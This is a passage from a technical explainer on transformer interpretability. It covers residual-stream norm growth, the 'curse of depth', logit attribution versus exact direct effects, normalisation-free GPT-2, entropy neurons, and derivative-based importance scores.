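The same addition matters less when the residual stream has a larger norm, and in a pre-norm model the stream's norm usually grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this by supposing that every layer adds an independent random vector of norm 1. Such vectors are orthogonal on average, so their squared norms add up, and after L layers the stream has a norm of about √L. Another vector of norm 1 then has a relative norm of about 1/√L, which is 0.5 after 4 layers and 0.1 after 100. To overwrite the stream, a layer must produce a vector of norm about √L.

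Untrained networks follow this rule closely. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) found that in untrained pre-norm networks of feed-forward blocks, the norm of the stream grows as the square root of the layer number. She measured each block's relative influence by dividing the size of the branch's derivative by that of the identity path around it. This ratio falls as 1/√layer because the normalisation divides the branch's input by the stream's growing size. In post-norm networks, the stream returns to the same size after each block, and the ratio stays constant.

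The decline also has a benefit. Everett trained small image classifiers at many depths and initial weight scales. The pre-norm versions learned the task in every configuration, but the post-norm versions fell to chance accuracy at large depths and weight scales. In her account, the deep blocks of a pre-norm network change the stream so little that they preserve the gradient but also add little computation.

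Training changes how the norm of the stream grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3 over all 48 layers, so a contribution of fixed size would be about one eighth as large relative to the stream at the end as at the beginning.

In GPT-2 XL, however, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers grow at about the same rate as the stream, although attention falls behind from around layer 30. The products of the value and output matrices also grow. Much of this increase only compensates for the stream's larger norm, so comparing these weights across layers could overstate how much the late layers matter. For example, if the last layer's output matrix is 8.3 times as large as the first layer's and the signals are otherwise alike, both layers add vectors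 of the same norm relative to the stream.

If a layer increases the stream's norm by 4.5 per cent, its contribution has a norm of at least 4.5 per cent of the stream's. This minimum applies when the contribution points exactly along the stream. A contribution at right angles to the stream needs a relative norm of √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30 to produce the same growth. One that partly opposes the stream can be larger still, and the stream may even shrink. The growth curve therefore can't replace a direct measurement of the contributions.

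How the stream's norm changes with depth varies widely between models. In the smallest GPT-2 models it grows faster than exponentially, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI it falls over part of the depth. One guess about why the norm grows is that a layer, which receives only the normalised stream, can more easily outweigh an old vector by adding a longer one than cancel it exactly. The source of the larger contributions is also uncertain. Weight decay discourages large matrices, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* considers it likely that the learned gains in front of each layer supply the extra scale. A rising gain in later layers would then be a response to the stream's growth.

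### The curse of depth

If later contributions become relatively small, many late layers might do little. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that nearly half of the layers in modern language models are less effective than expected, and blame pre-norm. They removed single layers from Llama 2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models without retraining and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th often barely changed the score. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model tested on a different task, the late layers mattered more than the early ones. Two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in the placement of normalisation showed the same contrast.

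Sun and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than these experiments. They assume that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, and show that the variance of the stream then grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If it grows exponentially, their bound on the derivative of the whole network levels off at a constant, which would mean that very deep layers pass their input on almost unchanged. If it grows linearly, the bound keeps rising with depth. The theory doesn't determine where in this range a given model falls, so the growth has to be measured.

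The paper also uses as evidence the angle between the stream at different layers, divided by 180 degrees to give a distance from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite direction). In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers were at a distance below 0.2 from the previous layer. But accumulation alone produces such values. If every layer adds a vector of norm 1 at right angles to the others, the distance between neighbouring layers is 0.196 after the second layer and 0.06 after the thirtieth, even though every layer contributes something entirely new.

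In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) make this point for sixteen language models. They condense the similarity between all pairs of layers into one score, which equals the number of layers L if the layers' states are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly similar. If the layers make completely distinct contributions of equal size, the score is only 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 in a model with 32 layers. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored 20 to 44 per cent below this reference value, largely because their layers' contributions resemble one another. Relative to depth, networks with random weights scored close to the trained ones. The similarity of late states is therefore mostly a product of the architecture and doesn't show that layers are idle. This objection doesn't affect the layer-removal experiments.

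As a remedy, Sun and colleagues multiply the output of each normalisation layer by 1/√(layer number), which is 0.5 in layer 4 and 0.125 in layer 64. This adds no parameters. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance after the last layer reached 175 without the factor and about 25 with it (RMS values of about 13 and 5). Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in this model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with one billion parameters. Learned multipliers on each branch, including LayerScale, made the smaller model worse than the ordinary version.

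It is less clear that the factor makes late layers contribute more. In the random-vector model, layer 64 has a relative norm of about 0.13 without the factor. If each contribution shrinks in proportion to its input, the factor reduces layer 64's contribution to 0.125 and the norm of the stream before it to about 2.2, so its relative norm falls to 0.06. Any gain in the use of late layers must therefore come from what the layers learn during training.

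The evidence is mixed on whether the 1/√layer factor helps models use their later layers. When Sun and colleagues removed late layers from their 130-million-parameter model, accuracy dropped more with the factor than without it. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) used three diagnostics to measure how models use depth, found no discernible benefit from the factor, and concluded that it concentrates computation in earlier layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained much deeper models and tuned the learning rate for each method. Models with the factor got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256. That paper promotes a competing method, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

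There is stronger evidence for the underlying problem than for this remedy. In controlled experiments, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found that deeper pre-norm models use their layers less effectively and that the variance after the last layer rises with depth. It compared models of the same width, so the deeper models also had more parameters.

### Small late contributions that still change predictions

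Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured both contributions and effects in Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released model from Meta, using ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. The relative norms of the layers were fairly steady through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

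The cosine with the stream changed at the same point. It was mostly positive in the early layers. In the rest of the first half, the contributions tended to point against the stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. In the second half they tended to point along it, strengthening what was already there. Csordás and colleagues caution that a layer can erase one feature while writing another, and the cosine would not show the new feature.

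To measure effects, the researchers skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much every later layer's contribution and the output probabilities changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later layers' contributions much less than skipping one in the first half, but the late layers were just as important for the predictions. A layer with a small relative norm could matter as much to the output as one with a large norm.

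These two findings are compatible because the length of a vector does not determine its effect on the prediction. Suppose the last stream vector is (100, 1) and the model prefers token A to token B whenever the second entry is positive. A late component that adds (0, −2) has a relative norm of 0.02 and a projection share of 0.0002 in the resulting vector (100, −1), yet it changes the preferred token to B. Adding (50, 0) gives a relative norm of 0.5 but leaves the preference unchanged. Late layers can therefore change the prediction by making small changes in directions that affect the final matrix's output.

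Another experiment supports this explanation. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the change at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had barely any effect, except for some layers at the very top. Layers in the second half appear to adjust the prediction for the current token and to produce few intermediate results that later tokens use. When the researchers converted the stream at each layer directly into token probabilities, the probabilities began to approach the final prediction about halfway through the network.

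Part of the contrast comes from how the results were summarised. The relative norms are averages, while the reported change in the prediction is the maximum over all tokens and prompts. The researchers chose the maximum because some late layers might be needed only rarely. A layer that is decisive for one token in a thousand would have a small average contribution but a large maximum effect.

The choice of output measure may also explain why the late layers seemed nearly dispensable in Sun and colleagues' work but important in Csordás and colleagues' work. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question changes only if another option overtakes its first choice, so the probabilities can shift considerably without any loss of accuracy. Removing layers also harms performance on mathematics problems more than on most other tasks.

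The drop in relative norm also appears in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, but late contributions are steadier in the Qwen 3 series. Qwen3-32B uses all of its layers, and its early layers are less important than its late ones. The early layers seem to collect information in the residual stream without building on one another, and the model starts combining information across tokens at around layer 40.

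### Choices that change the result

A relative norm summarises many tokens, so it can depend on which tokens are measured. Ten mathematics problems may give a different profile from a sample of web pages, and within a problem the question may differ from the answer. The first token needs particular care because many language models give it an extremely long vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gahtan and colleagues report that the norm at the first position reaches 310 times the usual level in layer 2. Excluding that position increased the gap between the model and their reference from 24 to 41 per cent. Gemma 3 12B, the model that had scored above the reference, fell below it after every correction for the first token or for unusually long vectors.

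A hypothetical text of 100 tokens shows how much the method of averaging matters. The stream has norm 10 on every token except the first. Component A adds a vector of norm 2 to every token, and it acts after the first token's stream has already reached norm 3,100. Component B acts earlier, when the first token's stream still has norm 10, and adds a vector of norm 3,100 to that token and one of norm 1 to each of the others.

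| Summary of the relative norm | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios for each token | 0.198 | 3.20 |
| Median of the ratios | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean contribution divided by mean stream | 0.049 | 2.20 |
| Any of these without the first token | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The median is larger for A, but the mean is 16 times larger for B. Both are correct descriptions of the data. For questions about ordinary tokens, the median or a mean without the first token is more informative, with the first token reported separately. Leaving it out altogether would hide B's most unusual property, which could affect other tokens because they can attend to the first one.

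The last choice is the denominator. Csordás and colleagues divide the norm of the attention output by the norm of the stream before the layer, and the norm of the feed-forward output by the norm of the stream after attention has been added. For a whole layer, they divide the norm of the two outputs' sum by the norm of the stream before the layer. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), attention adds (−5, 0) and the feed-forward network adds (5, 0). The relative norms are then 0.5 for attention, 1.0 for the feed-forward network and 0 for the whole layer. The feed-forward network has a higher relative norm than attention, although their outputs have the same length, because attention has halved the stream. Dividing both norms by the norm of the stream before the layer gives 0.5 for each, and the outputs' projection shares in the final sum are −0.5 for attention and 0.5 for the feed-forward network.

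## Measuring the direct effect on the output

If a model's output uses only the second entry of the last stream vector, a contribution of (50, 0) adds nothing to that entry, despite the contribution's length. To find out whether a contribution's direction matters to the output, analysts compare it with the tokens' output vectors. A token's output vector is its row in the final matrix, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the normalised stream. Two measures use this comparison and differ only in how they treat the divisor of the final normalisation.

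### Attribution and the exact direct effect

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into one term for each component. Let r be the last stream vector, c a contribution to it, u the output vector of a token and ρ(r) the divisor of the final normalisation. With the gains folded into the final matrix, the attribution is

attribution = u·c / ρ(r)

Analysts use the divisor that the complete network produced and don't recompute it without c. They call this freezing the normalisation. For LayerNorm, they first subtract the average of c's entries from each entry.

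The exact direct effect removes c from the last stream vector and recomputes the divisor:

direct effect = u·r / ρ(r) − u·(r − c) / ρ(r − c)

All other contributions keep their recorded values, so this measure leaves out whatever c changed in later layers.

If r = (3, 4), c = (0, 4) and an RMSNorm has gains of 1, its divisor is √12.5 ≈ 3.54 for r and √4.5 ≈ 2.12 for r − c.

| Output vector | Logit with c | Logit without c | Direct effect | Attribution |
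|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.85 | 1.41 | −0.57 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The contribution is zero along the direction (1, 0), so its attribution to the first token is 0. It still lowers that token's logit by 0.57, because it increases the divisor, which shrinks what the rest of the stream adds to the logit. The rest of the stream adds nothing to the second token's logit, so for that token the attribution equals the contribution's actual effect.

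Rearranging the formulas gives the difference between them:

direct effect − attribution = u·(r − c) · (1/ρ(r) − 1/ρ(r − c))

The difference is large if c changes the divisor noticeably and the rest of the stream gives the token a large logit. The projection share from the previous section predicts how much c changes the divisor. Removing a short contribution with a share of 0.02 lowers the divisor by about 2 per cent. If the rest of the stream supplies a logit of 15, the smaller divisor raises it by about 0.3. This would offset the loss of an attribution of 0.3, so a component with that attribution would have a direct effect of almost zero.

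Attributions, unlike direct effects, sum to the logit. The two parts of r, (3, 0) and (0, 4), have attributions of 0.85 and 0 to the first token, whose logit is 0.85. Their direct effects are 0.85 and −0.57, which sum to 0.28. An analyst therefore needs attributions to divide a logit among its sources, and the direct effect to find how much removing a component would lower the logit. The exact direct effect takes little more computation than the attribution, because once u·r and u·c are known, it requires only one new divisor for each component and token position.

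### The error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues measured the difference in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For every attention head, they computed both measures for the logit of the correct next token, then divided the average absolute difference by the average absolute direct effect. The result was 49 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 66). In a copy of the model that they fine-tuned with its normalisation in place, it was 58 per cent.

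An average error of this size doesn't show how often attribution puts the heads in the wrong order. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) offers some reassurance. It compares the attributions of important neurons in one feed-forward layer with direct effects obtained by replacing the neurons' outputs. The results were essentially the same, differing only in magnitude. However, these were a few neurons chosen for their importance to one task, comparing numbers, and a small correction to the divisor matters less for a component with a large attribution. Baroni and colleagues averaged over all heads on general text.

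The choice of output measure may also inflate the 49 per cent. Subtracting the same vector from every token's output vector lowers all logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, subtracting (1, 1) turns the output vectors into (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The attribution of c to the first token changes from 0 to −1.13, so a single logit fails the invariance test that raw gains failed. A difference between two logits passes the test, since the attribution to the second token minus that to the first is 1.13 in both versions.

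An offset common to all the logits also magnifies the divisor's effect on each one. Suppose two tokens have logits of −100 and −104, and removing a component makes the divisor 1 per cent smaller. The logits become about −101 and −105, so each falls by about 1, but the difference between them grows by only 0.04. Baroni and colleagues report the error for the correct token's logit, not for the difference between two tokens' logits, so some of that error could come from a shared shift that doesn't affect the probabilities.

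Oskin (2026) ran into this problem when removing components from GPT-2 for the preprint *Through the Looking Glass*. The predicted token's raw logit changed in the opposite direction from what the attributions implied. Oskin recommends measuring the margin instead, which is the predicted token's logit minus its strongest competitor's. The margin removes any shift common to all the logits, but not the rescaling. In the two-token example, c's direct effect on the second token's lead over the first is 1.70, while attribution gives 1.13.

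### Removing the normalisation

If the divisor is a constant, the formulas for attribution and direct effect are algebraically identical. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this in a version of GPT-2 Small without normalisation, where the error was 0 per cent.

Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisors one at a time because replacing them all at once damaged the model beyond repair. For GPT-2 Small, each training step used about half a million tokens. After 20 steps, they fixed the divisor in front of the first feed-forward layer at its current average over tokens, then did the same for the next feed-forward layer every two steps. They continued with the divisors for queries and keys, then those for values, and replaced the final one at step 104. They kept training until step 300 so that the model could adapt. They also penalized differences in the size of the stream between token positions,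 because these had made training unstable.

The table shows the loss on text from The Pile. Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning text.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with normalisation | Fine-tuned without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
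| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without normalisation have losses 0.025 to 0.096 higher than the originals. Fine-tuning alone accounts for part of this increase, and for nearly all of it in GPT-2 Large. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap with the models that kept their normalisation. GPT-2 XL's extreme average loss on the unfiltered text came from three of the 10,000 sequences, which contained unfamiliar combinations of control characters or line breaks.

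Baroni and colleagues first concluded that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". A later version of the paper, retitled *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that normalisation is not essential for comparable performance in these models. The largest of them has 1.5 billion parameters, and the experiments don't show whether the procedure works for much larger ones.

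An attribution that is exact in the model without normalisation may be wrong for the original model. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first token's residual stream reached about 3,600 with normalisation and stayed between roughly 300 and 500 without it. The share of heads that put at least 30 per cent of their attention on the first token was 55 per cent with normalisation and 45 per cent without it. The components therefore add different vectors in the two models. To answer a question about the original model, it is safer to compute the exact direct effect in that model than to reuse an attribution from the modified one.

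Many researchers also expected that removing normalisation would improve attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate how the output would change if a component's activation on one input replaced its activation on another. Normalisation seemed a likely source of error because its output hardly changes when the stream grows without changing direction, so the derivative in that direction is close to zero. Baroni and colleagues tested the estimates on 480 prompts that make the model choose between names. They replaced the stream in front of each layer and compared the actual changes with the estimated ones. Removing the normalisation did not help. Their improvement score, which is positive when the errors get smaller, averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They suspect that the remaining nonlinear steps in the network cause most of the error.

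### Neurons that act through the divisor

Some neurons have almost no attribution to any token but still change the predictions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last feed-forward layer whose outgoing weight vectors are unusually long. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so these neurons presumably do something useful. Yet their weight vectors point in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues call them entropy neurons, after the measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities, and other researchers call them confidence neurons.

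To find neurons that have large weights but little direct effect on the output, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine between a neuron's outgoing weights and every token's output vector, then took the variance of these cosines over the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron shifts all logits by similar amounts, relative to the lengths of the output vectors, and so changes the probabilities little. In GPT-2 Small, a few neurons have both a low variance and a large weight norm.

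A singular value decomposition of the final matrix explains how this is possible. The decomposition lists directions in the stream together with the matrix's gain on each. GPT-2 Small has 768 directions, and the gains drop to almost zero at around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions therefore have almost no effect on the logits except through the normalisation. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions.

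Adding a vector in that space increases the stream's norm, and therefore the divisor. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with logits of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 0.88. A neuron then adds a vector in an ignored direction and doubles the stream's norm. Both logits halve, to 2 and 1, and the first token's probability drops to 0.73. The neuron's attribution to both tokens is zero, but it has made the model less confident without changing which token is more likely.

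Stolfo and colleagues measured this effect on 25,600 tokens of web text by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and recording the absolute change in the loss, once with the normal divisor and once with the divisor frozen. They call the change with a frozen divisor the direct effect and the full change the total effect. Under the definition used here, the full change belongs to the exact direct effect, because no other layer follows these neurons and the change reaches the output only through the final normalisation and the final matrix.

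Freezing the divisor greatly reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, fixing these neurons at their average values changed the entropy of the predictions but rarely changed the most likely token. When a text repeats an earlier passage, these neurons reduce the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't.

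The models without normalisation provide a further test of this explanation, because they divide by a constant and so the neurons should have no effect. Baroni and colleagues fixed the three strongest confidence neurons of GPT-2 Medium at their average values. In the original model, entropy fell by more than 3 per cent and the loss changed by about 0.1 per cent. In the model without normalisation, neither changed. In both models, these neurons had long weight vectors that pointed mostly into the ignored directions, so the weights looked much the same whether or not the neurons had an effect.

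The models without normalisation were also too confident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the model's predicted probabilities matched its accuracy less well. The disabled neurons may explain some of the difference between models with and without normalisation, but not all of it. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three of these neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had normalisation, its entropy matched that of the version without normalisation, but the losses still differed by about 0.06.

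### Contributions that cancel

Attributions add up to the logit. Because some components raise the logit and others lower it, a component's percentage share depends on which total is the denominator. For example, if nine components have attributions of 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 and −4, the first is 100% of the net total of 6, but 37.5% of the positive total of 16.

| Total | Size | Share of the largest component | Components needed for 90 per cent |
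|---|---|---|---|
| Net (all values with their signs) | 6 | 100% | 1 |
| Positive values only | 16 | 38% | 4 |
| Absolute values | 26 | 23% | 7 |

One of the nine components contributes 6 to the logit, which equals the net total. The next four raise the sum to 16, or 267 per cent of the net, and the negative contributions bring it back down to 6. If we looked only at the net total, the other eight components would seem superfluous, because their contributions cancel out.

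In real models, the choice matters far more. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and divided it into 46,080 components. Each is either a feed-forward neuron or one channel of an attention head's value vector, together with its outgoing weights. Oskin computed the attribution of every component to the token that the model considered most likely, after subtracting the average output vector from that token's own. For 115 predictions, the median number of components needed to reach 90 per cent was:

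| Total | Components | Share of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive values only | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute values | 23,971 | 52% |

The attributions and predictions are the same in all three rows. Oskin found a similar gap between the net and absolute counts in twelve models from other developers, five of which appear below.

| Model | Net | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
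| OPT, 125 million parameters | 31 | 3,291 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 81 | 21,390 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 208 | 66,695 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 191 | 210,394 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 330 | 194,783 |

The choice of total even changes which model needs more components. Mistral needs more than Qwen2.5 7B to reach 90 per cent of the net total, but fewer to reach 90 per cent of the absolute total.

Oskin argues that the net count is the right one and that a prediction depends on a few dozen components. In Oskin's view, most components write vectors that serve other purposes but happen to have small positive or negative products with any given token's output vector, and the absolute count wrongly treats these products as part of the prediction. As evidence, Oskin examined pairs of contexts with the same last four tokens but different predictions. The contributions against the losing token were no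 different from those against any other token, so the opposing components did not seem to form a mechanism for rejecting it.

Removal experiments also support keeping the sign of each contribution. Oskin removed the 64 highest-ranked components and divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all other logits. The ratio was 5.5 when components were ranked by signed contribution and 3.2 when they were ranked by absolute value. An absolute ranking includes components with negative contributions, and removing those can raise the predicted token's logit.

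This supports the signed ranking, but it doesn't justify stopping at 53. Using the positive-only total gives the same order for the supporting components but a much later cutoff. In Oskin's model, the negative contributions add up to a median of 20 times the net, so the positive ones must add up to about 21 times. On a typical prediction, the top 53 components would then provide only about 4 per cent of all positive contributions. They reach 90 per cent of the net because the calculation leaves out thousands of other positive contributions, along with the negative ones that offset them.

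The net count hardly depends on the 90 per cent threshold, but for the same reason this is weak evidence for the count. The count falls by about a fifth at a threshold of 80 per cent and rises by about a fifth at 99 per cent. The running sum of the ranked contributions is still far below its peak when it passes the net, so a slightly higher threshold adds only a few more components. Oskin instead attributes the stability to a long tail of contributions that cancel.

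### Reporting a share

The safest report gives the attribution in logits along with the positive and negative totals. For the nine components above, it would give +6 for the largest component and totals of +16 and −10. A reader can compute any of the three percentages from these numbers. Percentages of the net become meaningless when the net is close to zero.

To interpret a count of components, readers need the same information plus the size of each component. When Oskin treated each attention head as one component instead of 64 channels, the net count fell from 53 to 24, and attention's share of the selected components rose from 27 to 45 per cent. Positive and negative contributions from channels within a head cancel before the components are counted, so using larger components gives smaller positive and negative totals.

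The count also depends on which predictions are included. Oskin included only those to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, and found that more confident predictions needed fewer components. A poor model can also have a low count. In one failed training run, which ended with a much higher prediction error than the others, a single component was enough to reach 90 per cent of the net effect.

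A report should also state which parts of the logit the total leaves out. Oskin's net total covers neurons and attention channels but not the embeddings, which reach the final matrix through the residual stream. When Oskin set every neuron and attention channel at the predicting position to zero, the embedding alone produced the same token in 12 per cent of 150 predictions. Entropy neurons would be nearly absent from all three counts, because attribution with a frozen divisor gives them values close to zero.

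These shares describe only what reaches the output directly. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the 16 strongest components from either half had a similar effect, changing 32 per cent of predictions for the later half and 29 per cent for the earlier half. Early components can also affect the output through later layers, and attribution doesn't count that indirect effect. Adding up the attributions of several components doesn't predict the effect of removing them together either. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of the sum of their attributions, because the remaining components received different inputs and partly compensated for the removal.

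## Sensitivity: derivatives and what they predict

The attributions in the previous section leave out a component's effects on later layers. A derivative includes those effects, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes along every path from the component to the output and adds the products. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes the derivative of one number, such as a logit or the loss, with respect to every parameter and activation in a single backward pass. However, a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a component is often a large change.

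Suppose a gate g multiplies the output u of a branch before the branch joins the sum:

y = h + g·u

Here h is the rest of the sum. The derivative of y with respect to g is u, which does not depend on the gate's value. A gate of 0.1 on a signal of 50 has a sensitivity of 50, while a gate of 1 on a signal of 0.5 has a sensitivity of 0.5. If u is a vector, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is the dot product of u and the loss's gradient at y, so it depends on the direction of u as well as its length.

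Sensitivity also depends on which number the model stores as a parameter. In *What Layers When*, each gate g is the sigmoid of a bias b that starts at 5. The derivative of y with respect to b is g(1 − g)·u, or about 0.0066·u at the start of training. This is about 150 times smaller than the derivative with respect to g, which is u.

The table below gives the main derivative-based scores for y = 1·p + 0.1·q, where p and q are independent. The last row assumes that training has already minimised a squared error.

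| Question | Score | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does y change per unit of the signal? | Derivative with respect to the signal | 1 | 0.1 |
| How much does y change per unit of the coefficient? | Derivative with respect to the coefficient (RMS) | 0.5 | 50 |
| How far does y move, in its own standard deviations, when the signal moves by one of its own? | Standardised coefficient | 0.16 | 0.99 |
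| What share of the variance of y comes from the signal? | Variance-based index | 3% | 97% |
| How much would y change without the term, judging by the slope? | Gradient times value (RMS) | 0.5 | 5 |
| How much would the loss rise without the term? | Second-order removal cost | 0.125 | 12.5 |

### Slopes adjusted for spread

A raw derivative, like a raw regression coefficient, depends on units. Scaling a signal up by 100 in one layer and back down in the next divides the derivative with respect to that signal by 100.

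Song and Li rank a network's input variables by the derivative of the loss with respect to each one. They average the derivative's absolute value or square over the data, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. They recommend multiplying the absolute version by the input's standard deviation, or the squared version by its variance, if the inputs differ in scale. In linear regression, the unadjusted absolute score is proportional to the size of the coefficient, so p's score would be ten times q's. After the adjustment, q's score would be six times p's.

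The standardised coefficient, Achen's dispersion importance, also divides by the standard deviation of the output. A variance-based index needs no slope, so it also applies to nonlinear functions. For q it is

Var(E[y | q]) / Var(y)

where E[y | q] is the average of y over all inputs with the same q. The term 0.1·q has variance 9 and p has variance 0.25, so q accounts for 9/9.25, or 97 per cent. In a linear sum of independent signals, this index equals the square of the standardised coefficient.

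The shares stop adding up to 100 per cent when the signals are correlated. If p and q were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the index would be 98 per cent for q and 37 per cent for p, because each signal partly predicts the other. The index can also miss signals that are multiplied together. If y = g·u, where g and u vary independently around zero, knowing one factor does not change the average of y, so both indices are 0. A second version, the total index, measures the average variance that remains when every other signal is fixed, as a share of Var(y), and equals 1 for both factors. It is therefore safer to compute both versions for gates that depend on the input.

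All these scores describe the trained network, including its mistakes. In one of Song and Li's simulations, 64 of 784 inputs carried information about the class, but only through their variance. The first network misclassified 49.4 per cent of the test cases, little better than guessing, so its derivatives were a poor guide to which inputs mattered. Their procedure, which repeatedly removes low-scoring inputs and continues training, kept only 23 of the 64 on average, but the final network's error was only 0.47 per cent.

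### Gradient times value

Multiplying a parameter's derivative by the parameter's value removes the dependence on scale. Suppose a weight w becomes w′ = λw and the next layer's weight v becomes v′ = v/λ, which leaves the network's function unchanged. In terms of the new weights, the loss is L′(w′, v′) = L(w′/λ, λv′), and the chain rule gives

∂L′/∂w′ = (1/λ) · ∂L/∂w

w′ · ∂L′/∂w′ = λw · (1/λ) · ∂L/∂w = w · ∂L/∂w

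The factor λ cancels, and the same argument works for v. In the earlier ReLU example, 3·max(0, 2x), the derivative of the output with respect to the incoming weight is 3 at x = 1, so the weight times the derivative is 2·3 = 6. With weights of 200 and 0.03, the derivative is 0.03, and the product is still 200·0.03 = 6.

The proof covers rescaling but not the change of basis inside an attention head. When S mixes the entries of the value matrix, an entry of 0, whose score must be 0, can become −1 and have a nonzero score. Only the sum of the scores over the whole matrix stays the same. This is less of a defect than it seems, because the effect of deleting a single entry also differs before and after the change of basis.

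Gradient times value is useful mainly as an estimate of removal. Removing w means changing it by −w, and a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the current slope in a straight line, predicts

L(0) − L(w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

If the output y of the weighted sum replaces the loss, the prediction is exact because y is linear in each coefficient. The product for q is 0.1·q, which is q's contribution.

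In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) extend the estimate from single weights to whole neurons. They place a gate with the value 1 after each neuron and show that the derivative with respect to the gate equals the sum of gradient times value over the parameters that feed directly into it. This sum estimates the effect of removing the neuron with all its incoming weights. They square it because removing a neuron can raise or lower the loss.

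The gate must come after any normalisation. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, the rank correlation between this score and the measured effect of removal was 0.955 for the first convolution in each block when the gate followed batch normalisation, and 0.275 when the gate came before it. During training, batch normalisation divides each channel by its spread in the current batch, which cancels a small change in the gate. The derivative is then close to zero even for a channel whose removal would have a large effect.

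The same thing happens to a matrix whose output goes straight into an RMSNorm. Apart from the effect of the small constant in the normalisation, the matrix's scale doesn't affect the loss, so the derivative with respect to that scale is zero. This derivative is the sum of gradient times value over all the entries, so a first-order estimate predicts that removing the entire matrix would not change the loss.

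### Removal cost at an optimum

Derivatives can also miss a weight's contribution after training, because training stops where the average gradient is close to zero. For example, a linear unit might predict a target t as a sum of terms w·x, with training having minimised the average of ½e², where e is the target minus the prediction. At the minimum, the derivative of this average with respect to each weight, −E[e·x], is zero, so gradient times value gives every weight a score of 0.

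Without one of the terms, the error becomes e + w·x, and the average loss is

½E[(e + w·x)²] = ½E[e²] + w·E[e·x] + ½w²·E[x²]

The first part is the old loss and the middle part is zero, so removal costs exactly

½ · w² · E[x²]

For q this is ½ · 0.01 · 2,500 = 12.5, and for p it is ½ · 1 · 0.25 = 0.125. These two results differ by a factor of 100 because the RMS values of the two terms differ by a factor of 10.

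Optimal Brain Damage, an early pruning method by LeCun and colleagues, applies the same idea to any network. It scores a weight by its square times the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, which is E[x²] for the linear unit. A later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix H of second derivatives (the Hessian) and estimates the increase in loss from removing w as w² / (2·[H⁻¹]), where [H⁻¹] is the diagonal entry of the inverse that belongs to w. This estimate allows for the other parameters adjusting after the removal. For example, if the linear unit has a trainable constant, the constant can replace the average of 4 that 0.1·q contributed. Removing q then increases the loss by ½ · 0.01 · 900 = 4.5 instead of 12.5, because the network loses only the variation in q.

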